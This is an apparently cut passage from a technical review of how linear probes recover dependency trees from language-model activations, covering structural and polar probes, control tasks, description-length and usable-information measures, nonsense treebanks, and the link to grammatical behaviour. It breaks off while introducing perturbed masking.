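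Probes are usually linear because a more powerful one might learn the grammar during its own training instead of reading it from the network's activations. Some researchers accept that risk, as Belinkov and colleagues did in 2017 when they used probes with a hidden layer to read inflectional features from translation networks. John Hewitt, who devised the best-known syntactic probe, points out in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe shows only whether a network encodes something in a form that this kind of probe can extract, which doesn't directly answer whether the network has learned it. Part of even a linear probe's accuracy may come from its own training, a problem that Hewitt and Liang (2019) try to measure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

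### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a method for testing whether activations encode an entire tree, which a probe for one property cannot show. The method relies on the fact that the number of steps between each pair of words fully determines a tree, because the tree connects the words that are one step apart. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that undirected trees and tables of such distances correspond one to one. If the distances between the activations for a sentence's words matched the distances in its tree, one could reconstruct the tree from the activations.

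Activations also encode meaning, position and much else, so the raw distances between them are unlikely to match. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a match after a linear transformation, given by a matrix B. The predicted distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

the squared length of the difference between their activations once B has transformed it. The same B has to work for every word in every sentence. Training finds the B that minimises

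Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |,

where s ranges over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between the two words in the treebank's tree. A long sentence has many more pairs of words than a short one, and dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the result.

To recover a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes the predicted distance between each pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop.

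Suppose that in "The keys to the cabinet rattle", B maps "rattle" to (0, 0), "keys" to (1, 0) and "cabinet" to (1, 1).

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Steps in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| rattle, keys | (1, 0) | 1² + 0² = 1 | 1 |
| keys, cabinet | (0, 1) | 0² + 1² = 1 | 1 |
| rattle, cabinet | (1, 1) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 2 |

The minimum spanning tree joins "rattle" to "keys" and "keys" to "cabinet". It does not join "rattle" to "cabinet", although they are next to each other in the sentence.

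Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. Part of the reason is geometric. In the full sentence, "keys" has three neighbours in the tree ("The", "cabinet" and "rattle"), each of which should be 1 from "keys" and 2 from the other two. This is impossible with ordinary distances. If "rattle" and "cabinet" are each 1 from "keys" and 2 from each other, "keys" must lie exactly halfway between them. The same holds for "rattle" and "The", so "The" and "cabinet" would have to be the same point. With squared distances, each link can run perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links on the path between them. The sentence has five links, so five dimensions are enough to encode its tree exactly.

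These distances do not show which of two linked words is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of each transformed activation, ‖Bhᵢ‖², matched the word's depth, its number of steps from the root. The deeper word in each linked pair is the dependent.

### Results against baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They probed two sizes of BERT, as well as ELMo, an older language model based on LSTMs. Their main score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of links in the correct tree that also appear in the recovered tree, regardless of direction.

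| Source of the distances | Links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, with no context | 26.8 |
| Every word simply linked to the next | 48.9 |
| Averages of word vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through a random, untrained LSTM | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Linking each word to the next recovers almost half of the links, because many English words stand next to their heads. The fairest comparison for BERT-large is the untrained LSTM, which mixes information between words without having learned how. Its trees were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations. BERT-large recovers more than half of the links that this baseline misses. The depth probe also identified the root of about 90% of sentences.

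The probe can recover the trees from a small subspace of the activations. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but using B to project them into more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the probe's scores.

The probe tests the strict hypothesis that a single measure of distance encodes the position of every word relative to every other, so its score does not estimate all the syntactic information in the activations. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the probe with a more conventional parser that has the same number of adjustable weights. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including 11.1 percentage points more in English. Some information about the tree is therefore linearly available in a form other than squared distance.

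### Adding the type of relation

The structural probe treats "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" alike, because both have a verb linked to two nouns. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction of the line between two linked words. Their polar probe is a single matrix B that has to satisfy two objectives. One is the structural probe's loss. The other takes the difference vector for each link, s = h(dependent) − h(head), and compares it with the vector s′ for another link through

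(cos(Bs, Bs′) − y)²,

where y is 1 if the two links are of the same type and 0 if they are not. Training minimises the average of this quantity over many pairs of links, which pushes links of the same type to be parallel and links of different types to be perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction for each type and picks the closest match. A vector that points the opposite way indicates the same type with the head and dependent reversed.

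In the worked example, the subject link from "rattle" to "keys" is (1, 0) and the link from "keys" to its modifier "cabinet" is (0, 1), so the two are already perpendicular. With the determiners, however, the two objectives conflict. If the links from "keys" to "The" and from "cabinet" to "the" both run one unit along a third dimension, the determiners land at (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their squared distance is 1, but they are three steps apart in the tree. No probe can meet both objectives exactly in a sentence like this, so the trained probe has to be a compromise between them.

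Despite this compromise, the polar probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe on the English Web Treebank, which contains text from blogs, emails, reviews and newsgroups. It was also much better at separating types. Given one pair of links of the same type and one pair of different types, the same-type pair was more nearly parallel 95% of the time with the polar probe, 74% with the structural probe and 80% in the raw activations. With a randomly initialised network the figure was 50%, which is chance. The structural probe's result is unsurprising because it was not trained to separate types. The random network is the more informative comparison, because it shows that the polar probe could not produce this arrangement from just any set of vectors.

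A stricter score counts a link as correct only if its direction and type are correct too. BERT-large scored 70.2%, Meta's Llama 2 scored 62.9% and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.6%. Diego-Simón and colleagues also plotted the words of "The book fascinates my teacher" with and without a relative clause after "book". The words of the main clause stayed in almost the same places, which suggests that the code is consistent across sentences of different complexity.

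Other linear methods can also recover types and directions. *Sort by Structure* (2022) describes DepProbe, by Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, which uses one matrix for distances and another for labels. DepProbe identifies the most probable root, points every link away from it, and takes each link's type from the dependent's label. The polar probe performs about as well with one matrix, but because both succeed, accuracy alone cannot establish that the network encodes relation types as angles.

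### Controlled sentences

An average over a treebank can hide systematic errors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) therefore trained structural and polar probes on the English Web Treebank as before, but tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences with three kinds of structure, each with one to three levels of nesting. They used layer 16 of Llama 2, Mistral and BERT-large.

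| Structure | Example with two levels | Effect of adding a level |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | The main subject and verb move apart, with another noun between them |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | The outer subjects and verbs move apart, and the innermost pair is deeper |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | The last clause is deeper, but each subject stays close to its verb |

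Some sentences also contained adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". These separate the subject from the verb without introducing another noun.

Distance between the words had the largest effect. In the sentences with adverbs, separating the subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Depth also affected accuracy. In ordinary treebank sentences, the probes did no better than the raw activations when the head was ten steps from the root. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but are also adjacent. The probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, so distance outweighed depth. In right-branching sentences, where distance is constant, accuracy was higher for the first and last clauses than for those in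 the middle.

By contrast, the predictability of the words made little difference to how well the probes did. If the probes mainly detected familiar combinations such as "dog" and "barks", they should have done worse on surprising words. This result favours the view that they detect something more abstract than word association, although what they detect still depends considerably on word order.

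The probes' most damaging failure is on sentences almost identical to the running example, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", which Diego-Simón and colleagues mention. When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the probes tended to link the verb to both nouns, and for Llama 2 the wrong parses outnumbered the right ones. In the worked example, this would happen if "cabinet" moved from (1, 1) to (0, 1). It would then be 1 from "rattle" and 2 from "keys", so the minimum spanning tree would attach it to the verb.

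Unlike language models in agreement tests, the polar probe did worse when the two nouns had the same number, probably because it has access to the verb's activation. When "rattle" is plural and "cabinet" is singular, the mismatch helps to exclude "cabinet" as the subject, but in "The keys to the cabinets rattle", both nouns match the verb. Changing the verb to the ungrammatical form also increased errors.

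Hewitt's earlier *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gave a more encouraging demonstration, using BERT-large and four sentences with a growing number of attractors. The subject and verb stayed close together in all four trees, and mostly did so even when the verb was ungrammatical, although other parts of the trees were wrong. The two results are compatible, because four sentences is a small sample and Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT.

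They suggest several causes. Most linked words in the training data are adjacent, which biases the probe towards short links. The network might also encode syntax in a curved space that a linear map distorts, or it might not encode the whole tree accurately. Transformers usually choose the right verb in sentences like these, so a wrong tree from the probe is not good evidence that the network has failed to identify the subject.

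### Differences between relations

Distance also affects some grammatical relations more than others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured the structural probe's accuracy on each of 42 relations in the Penn Treebank, using five transformers. The probe was most accurate on relations that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as the one between a passive verb and its auxiliary. It was least accurate on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The treebank contains about as many of these adverbial clauses as passive auxiliaries, so frequency does not explain the gap.

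Three factors together account for about 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base: the average distance between the linked words (on a logarithmic scale), the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the heads. To measure diversity, Vigneaux and colleagues use a form of entropy that allows for similarity between words,

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y),

where p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. If every head were completely unlike every other, this would be ordinary entropy. If all the heads were near-synonyms, it would be close to zero. Other things being equal, one extra bit of diversity goes with a fall of about 8 percentage points in accuracy.

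A grammar's notion of "subject" or "object" applies equally to any suitable words, so an ideally abstract code should not depend on how varied those words are. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect as a limit on abstraction in the networks, but it could also be a limit of the probe, which has to find one matrix that works for all the heads. Distance doesn't fully explain accuracy either. For clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of distances.

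A dependency tree may also be too coarse a target. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three trees, "him" or "he" is one step from the verb after it. But in all 13 language models they tested, the probe put these two words farther apart in the "expect" question than in the "see" question at most layers, and closer together in the "think" question. The differences were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3.

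Chen and Chin connect this to phases, which in Chomsky's later work are sections of a sentence that the grammar completes one at a time. "He ate" is inside a phase of its own, which might bring the vectors for the two words closer together. They acknowledge that this is an extra assumption, because phase theory doesn't cover distances between vectors. Parts of the pattern have simpler explanations. "To" separates the words in the "expect" question, and only "he ate" has a subject and a verb with tense. When Chen and Chin used "expect" with both kinds of clause, the distance was still larger for "him to eat" than for "he ate", but "to" still separated the words. The distance for "he ate" was also no longer consistently smaller than in the "see" question. They therefore used interventions to distinguish between these explanations. Still, the observation shows that a probe trained on dependency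 distances can respond to differences that those distances leave out. Methods such as perturbed masking don't use linguists' trees at all.

### Layers

Syntactic structure is usually easiest to decode in the middle layers or somewhat later. Hewitt and Manning got their best trees from layer 15 of BERT-large's 24, and the polar probe did best at layer 16 in BERT-large and in the 32-layer Llama 2 and Mistral models. Vigneaux and colleagues found the peak at the eighth of 12 layers in BERT-base and GPT-2, the ninth of 12 in DeBERTa and the fifteenth of 22 in ModernBERT. GPT-J was the exception, with its peak at the eighth of 28. In Chen and Chin's 13 models, accuracy similarly rose from the first layer to a plateau in the middle, then declined moderately towards the output.

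Probe accuracy rises at first because the earliest layers have had little opportunity to combine information from different words. The later decline probably occurs because the final layers produce a prediction, for which much of the sentence's structure is no longer relevant. In BERT, probes can generally decode simple properties, such as part of speech, from lower layers than more complex properties.

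BERT also seems to build trees in a particular order. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, tracked how separate parts of the tree develop from layer to layer and concluded that BERT links words into small groups first and joins those groups later. In the example sentence, "the" would be linked to "cabinet" before "keys" is linked to "rattle". Consistent with this, Vigneaux and colleagues found that links between distant words were easier to recover from deeper layers.

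Larger models do not necessarily yield better trees. BERT-base performed best of the five models Vigneaux and colleagues tested, recovering 3 percentage points more links than GPT-J, which is many times its size. A likely reason is that BERT reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model like GPT-J, the activation at "keys" cannot change once the network reaches "rattle", so only the verb's activation can reflect the link between them. Chen and Chin's models, all left-to-right, peaked at between 56% and 67% of links. These figures are not directly comparable with the 82.5% Hewitt and Manning reported for BERT, because the two studies used different treebanks.

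### Other languages

Most of this evidence is about English. The polar probe, the controlled sentences and the analysis of separate relations are all limited to English. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 160 works on linguistic information inside transformers and observed that individual papers tend to cover few languages, mostly English.

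Google trained a version of BERT on about a hundred languages. In the main multilingual result, Chi, Hewitt and Manning found in 2020 that structural probes recovered tree distances from this model in languages other than English, and that the relevant dimensions were approximately the same across languages. The difference vectors between grammatically linked words also formed clusters that largely matched linguists' relation types.

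These shared dimensions can be explained without appealing to universal grammar. A single network can save capacity by reusing the same code for similar patterns in different languages. The treebanks also follow an annotation scheme that linguists designed to describe different languages in the same terms, which makes it easier for one probe to fit them all. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest testing languages with freer word order than English, where the distance between two words may be a poorer guide to whether they are linked.

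## What a successful probe does and does not show

A probe can recover most of the links in a sentence's dependency tree from a language model's activations. Critics mostly accept this result but dispute what it means. The probe might learn grammar from its own training data, rely on the meanings of the words, or find a structure that the model computes but never uses. Researchers have devised a separate test for each possibility.

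### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful enough probe can learn to produce its labels from any input that identifies the words, as activations do. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. A control task gives each word a random label from the same set as the real ones, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. "Cabinet" might always count as a verb and "rattle" always as a preposition. The language model cannot have learned these assignments, so a probe that gets them right on new sentences must have memorised them word by word.

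When the task is to find each word's head, the control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
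|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear (one matrix compares two words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with the large hidden layer learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones. When predicting heads, it did slightly better on the random rules than on English syntax. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did little to stop it from learning the random tasks. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped a good deal and barely reduced accuracy on the real tasks.

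The more powerful probe also often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more powerful probe detected a sign of plurality and a sign of being a name separately, then combined them into a distinction that the network itself may not make.

Selectivity can also change how layers rank. The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to recover from the first layer, which would raise the probe's accuracy there even if that layer encoded grammar no better.

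A probe can be selective even when the network has learned nothing about context, because the network's input word vectors already carry each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang ran the same linear probe on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors, and it still reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode the property.

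*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which made the probe look unselective, but another test in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task. That assumption is doubtful because the random label depends only on the word, and the activation carries information about the word. A control task therefore measures how easily a probe can map word identity to labels, which is only one possible shortcut.

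Different shortcuts require different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from successive points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe could succeed just by detecting the position. One control assigns the same random label to all activations from a given position, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. A similar control for syntax would compare real syntactic links between words with false links of the same length, because distance in the string strongly affects syntactic probes.

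### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Accuracy measures how well a probe does at the end of training, but not how much training it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both. Suppose two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a clear relation to the labels, a probe can learn it from a few examples and predict the remaining labels, so the message can be short.

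In the version that is easier to implement, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both people train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

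For example, suppose 1,000 words each need the label "singular" or "plural", and the labels are sent in a block of 100 and then a block of 900. The first 100 labels take one bit each. If one probe, trained on those 100, gives every correct label in the second block a probability of 0.95, those labels take about 0.074 bits each and the whole message takes about 167 bits. If another probe gives them a probability of only 0.6, they take about 0.74 bits each and the message takes about 763 bits. The two probes might still be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels.

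Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two large hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight of them, while code length led to the right one in all ten. A second way of computing the length, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, produced similar results.

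They also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. The task was to name the grammatical relation between two given words. Encoding these relations took 175,000 bits using the word vectors alone, 106,000 using the first random layer and 74,000 using the first trained layer. Training therefore made the relations easier to learn, but randomly mixing in context accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. Researchers still use description-length probes, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

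### Activations cannot add information

A more basic objection is that a network cannot create information about syntax. Let S be a sentence, T its tree, and R all the activations at some layer. One can split the information that S and R jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T; S, R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R).

The network computes R from S alone, so R adds nothing for someone who already has the sentence, and I(T; R | S) is zero. The last term, I(T; S | R), cannot be negative. It follows that

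I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues applied the data-processing inequality to probing in 2020. It implies that a network's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. They contain the same amount whenever the sentence can be reconstructed from them, which may be as true of an untrained network as of a trained one. Measured this way, the amount of syntactic information does not show what the network has learned. Contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple, Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates the amount of information.

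The objection is weaker for a single activation. The activation at "cabinet" need not identify every earlier word, so it is a real discovery that a probe can decode the grammatical number of "keys" from it.

For whole layers, the usual reply is that what matters is the information a limited reader can extract. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to someone without the key. To make this precise, one chooses a family V of permitted probes and replaces ordinary uncertainty with the lowest average cost that any of them can achieve:

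H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R).

The usable information is then H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the lowest loss that probes in V can achieve without access to R. This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear probes, processing R can increase the usable information, just as decrypting a letter makes it readable.

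The results across layers support this reply. The data-processing inequality implies that information about the tree cannot increase from one layer to the next, yet probes recover more of the tree from the middle layers than from the first, so the information must become more accessible. Harding's first criterion, that a component must carry information about a property, is therefore more useful if "information" means usable information. Voita and Titov's code length fits this view because a short code requires a simple relation between activations and labels as well as high mutual information.

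This leaves open which probes to permit. The most relevant standard is what the rest of the network can extract from the activations. Attention heads apply linear maps to the activations they receive, so information that a linear probe can find is available to the next layer in one step. But a network also has nonlinear steps, and Hewitt and Liang found that probes with hidden layers could predict a word's syntactic head more accurately than bilinear ones, even after tuning for selectivity. A linear probe may therefore miss structure that the network can use.

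### Sentences that make no sense

Activations encode meaning as well as grammar, and the grammar can often be inferred from the meaning. In a sentence with "dog", "chased" and "ball", "dog" is almost certainly the subject. Linguists have long used nonsense sentences to separate the two, most famously Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but absurd.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, applied this idea to whole treebanks in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. Their program replaces each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, relation to its head and kinds of dependents. Further rules correct word forms, for example by changing "an" to "a". "The service was friendly and fast" becomes "The interior was nuclear and fresh", which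 has the same tree.

These rules matter because a nonsense sentence is a poor test of grammar if it is also ungrammatical. In a small check, two annotators judged about 78% of 39 English sentences from the new method to be grammatical, compared with 36% for the word-replacement method that Gulordava and colleagues used in 2018.

Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. They probed multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The scores below are the percentage of words for which the probe found both the right head and the right relation.

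| Language | BERT, ordinary | BERT, nonsense | mGPT, ordinary | mGPT, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
| English | 67.9 | 63.8 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| French | 70.4 | 66.1 | 64.0 | 57.3 |
| German | 80.2 | 76.2 | 79.9 | 71.8 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 63.6 |

The probes evidently benefit from meaning, but most of their success doesn't depend on it. On nonsense sentences, they still scored at least 15.9 percentage points higher than baselines that used word vectors without context or networks with random weights. In both multilingual models, accuracy fell more for finding a word's head than for naming the relation between the two. The drop was generally larger for mGPT, perhaps because it cannot use the words that follow.

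The test removes plausible combinations of words but keeps the word order and the function words, and each replacement is a word that has already appeared in the same grammatical role. If some nouns are usually subjects and others usually objects, a probe can still use that pattern. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements only by part of speech, the probes did worse. The probes may have been relying on such patterns, although the looser matching may also produce more ungrammatical sentences.

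### The grammar behind the labels

A probe can only find the structure that its labels describe, and linguists disagree about structure. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared two annotation schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", UD attaches "cabinet" to "keys" and the preposition to "cabinet", while SUD attaches the preposition to "keys" and "cabinet" to the preposition. In "The dog has chased the cat", the root is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD.

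Structural probes trained on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo for each language, recovered the UD trees more accurately on average. The advantage was about 3 percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and 4 points when the probe could combine all the layers. It exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. In Basque and Turkish, the probes tended to recover SUD trees more accurately, though mainly in BERT's earliest and last layers.

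The probe's better results on UD may reflect the shape of the trees, rather than show that language models organise sentences around content words, as UD does. SUD trees are taller because function words add extra steps between content words. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the more height SUD added in a language, the larger UD's advantage was, with a correlation of 0.82. In Korean, where the two kinds of tree are almost the same height, the probe did not do clearly better on either. They also ruled out the possibility that SUD trees are simply harder to learn, since a full parser built on BERT got 89.9% of heads correct for UD and 89.6% for SUD.

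The structural probe has trouble with deep trees, so the preference may come from the probe and not from the network. The researchers also made the SUD treebanks by converting the UD ones, so the two sets contain much the same information in different arrangements. A probe's success with one scheme is therefore weak evidence against the other.

The same problem affects claims about whole theories of grammar. Construction grammar treats language as a network of learned pairings between form and meaning, including abstract sentence patterns. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, tested four such patterns:

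- resultative, as in "She painted the wall red"
- caused motion, as in "He pushed the cart into the garage"
- ditransitive, as in "She gave him a book"
- the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top"

Liu and Wu took 200 examples of each of four patterns from fiction and trained linear probes to identify the pattern from a single activation. The probes were more than 90% accurate from BERT's second layer onwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Liu and Wu interpret this as support for construction grammar and even for the psychological reality of constructions.

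The result supports much less than that, because a probe could separate the four groups by detecting individual words or sequences of parts of speech. Every example of the "way" construction contains the word "way", and the search patterns that collected the other examples also required particular sequences. Liu and Wu tested each probe on sentences it had not seen, which guards against memorising sentences but not against using these cues. They report no control task and no comparison with an untrained network.

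The first-layer results are also odd, because the reported accuracy is near 25% for every word probed, including the object. If the object in the "way" sentences is "way" itself, a first-layer probe should recognise all of those sentences. By guessing among the other three groups, it would reach about 50% overall.

Even a perfect result would not favour construction grammar over its rivals, because a generative grammar also assigns different structures to these sentences. A better test of whether BERT encodes the patterns would hold the words constant, as in "She painted the wall red" and "She painted the red wall". Researchers would need sentences that the theories classify differently to decide between the theories.

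### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If language models rely on the trees that probes find, models with more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open-weight transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the activations and rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and compared each model's tree accuracy with its accuracy on the minimal pairs.

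Some networks may simply have richer activations than others, which could improve both scores without any direct connection between them. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that predicts how similar two words are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. Its target comes from word vectors that ignore context, so it should not depend on sentence structure. They fitted

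y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + ε,

where y is a model's BLiMP accuracy and x₁ is its probe score, and then a second equation that included the control score as well.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

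Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe explains, with a correction that can make it slightly negative. None of these relationships is statistically significant, and the control does about as well as the syntactic probes. A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are 10 percentage points more accurate would score only about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP.

In separate analyses of 13 grammatical phenomena, the only significant link among the syntactic probes was that the two structural probes predicted accuracy on agreement between words like "themselves" and their antecedents. This isolated link may be accidental, since the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. For subject-verb agreement, where the tree ought to matter most, the slopes for all three syntactic probes were slightly negative and far from significant.

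A whole tree includes many links that are irrelevant to a given contrast, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the one link that should matter, such as the link between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". In three of the four difficult sets of sentences they tested, the probe's success on this link matched the model's success on the minimal pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If a probe finds the link in half the sentences, the expected match rate is 50% even when the two successes are unrelated.

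In a comparison of sentences within each model, only 8 of BLiMP's 67 contrasts had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the pairs the model got right than for those it got wrong.

These results make it hard to treat a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they do not show that the two are unrelated. The structural probe's overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.6. The sample also mixes models that read in both directions with models that read from left to right. This difference affects how much of a syntax tree a probe can find, so it could obscure a relationship within either group. Agarwal and colleagues studied only English and only probes that project the activations linearly.

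The study also does not establish what causes the mismatch. The networks might choose verbs without using a tree, or they might use a tree that these probes recover poorly. Agarwal and colleagues did not run interventions, which could help decide between these explanations.

### Success rates across the literature

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles and found that 85% of the 147 probing-based studies among them reported recovering syntactic information. They caution that journals and conferences may favour positive results. English is the only language tested in 69% of the 337 articles, and BERT accounts for 30% of all the results the reviewers collected.

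Probing studies succeed at similar rates across grammatical phenomena, although models' behaviour differs considerably from one phenomenon to another. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably show how good a representation is or whether the network uses it. But the comparison is rough, because they classified each probing study as successful, mixed or unsuccessful, which could hide large differences in accuracy, whereas the behavioural results are scores.

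Researchers seem to have become more cautious about probes. In Graichen and colleagues' review, the number of probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of the method. Still, only 19% of the work they reviewed used interventions, and the rest was purely observational.

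## Methods that do not start from linguists' labels

A supervised probe finds only the kind of structure its labels describe, so one trained on a treebank could miss a way of organising sentences that no linguist had thought of. Several methods try to avoid this by taking their categories from the network. One builds trees from the influence words have on each other, while others group activations or break them into parts. Researchers still tend to use human categories later, when they score the trees or say what the groups and parts are.

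### Perturbed masking

*Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derived trees from BERT without training a probe. BERT learned to fill in hidden words, so it can process a sentence with gaps. If hiding a second word greatly changes the activation at the first gap, the second word must have strongly influenced that activation.

To measure the influence of "rattle" on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the researcher first hides "keys" and records BERT's activation at the gap. The researcher then hides "rattle" as well, runs BERT again and records the activation at the same gap. The impact of word j on word i is the distance between the two activations,

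f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(i hidden) − hᵢ(i and j hidden)‖.

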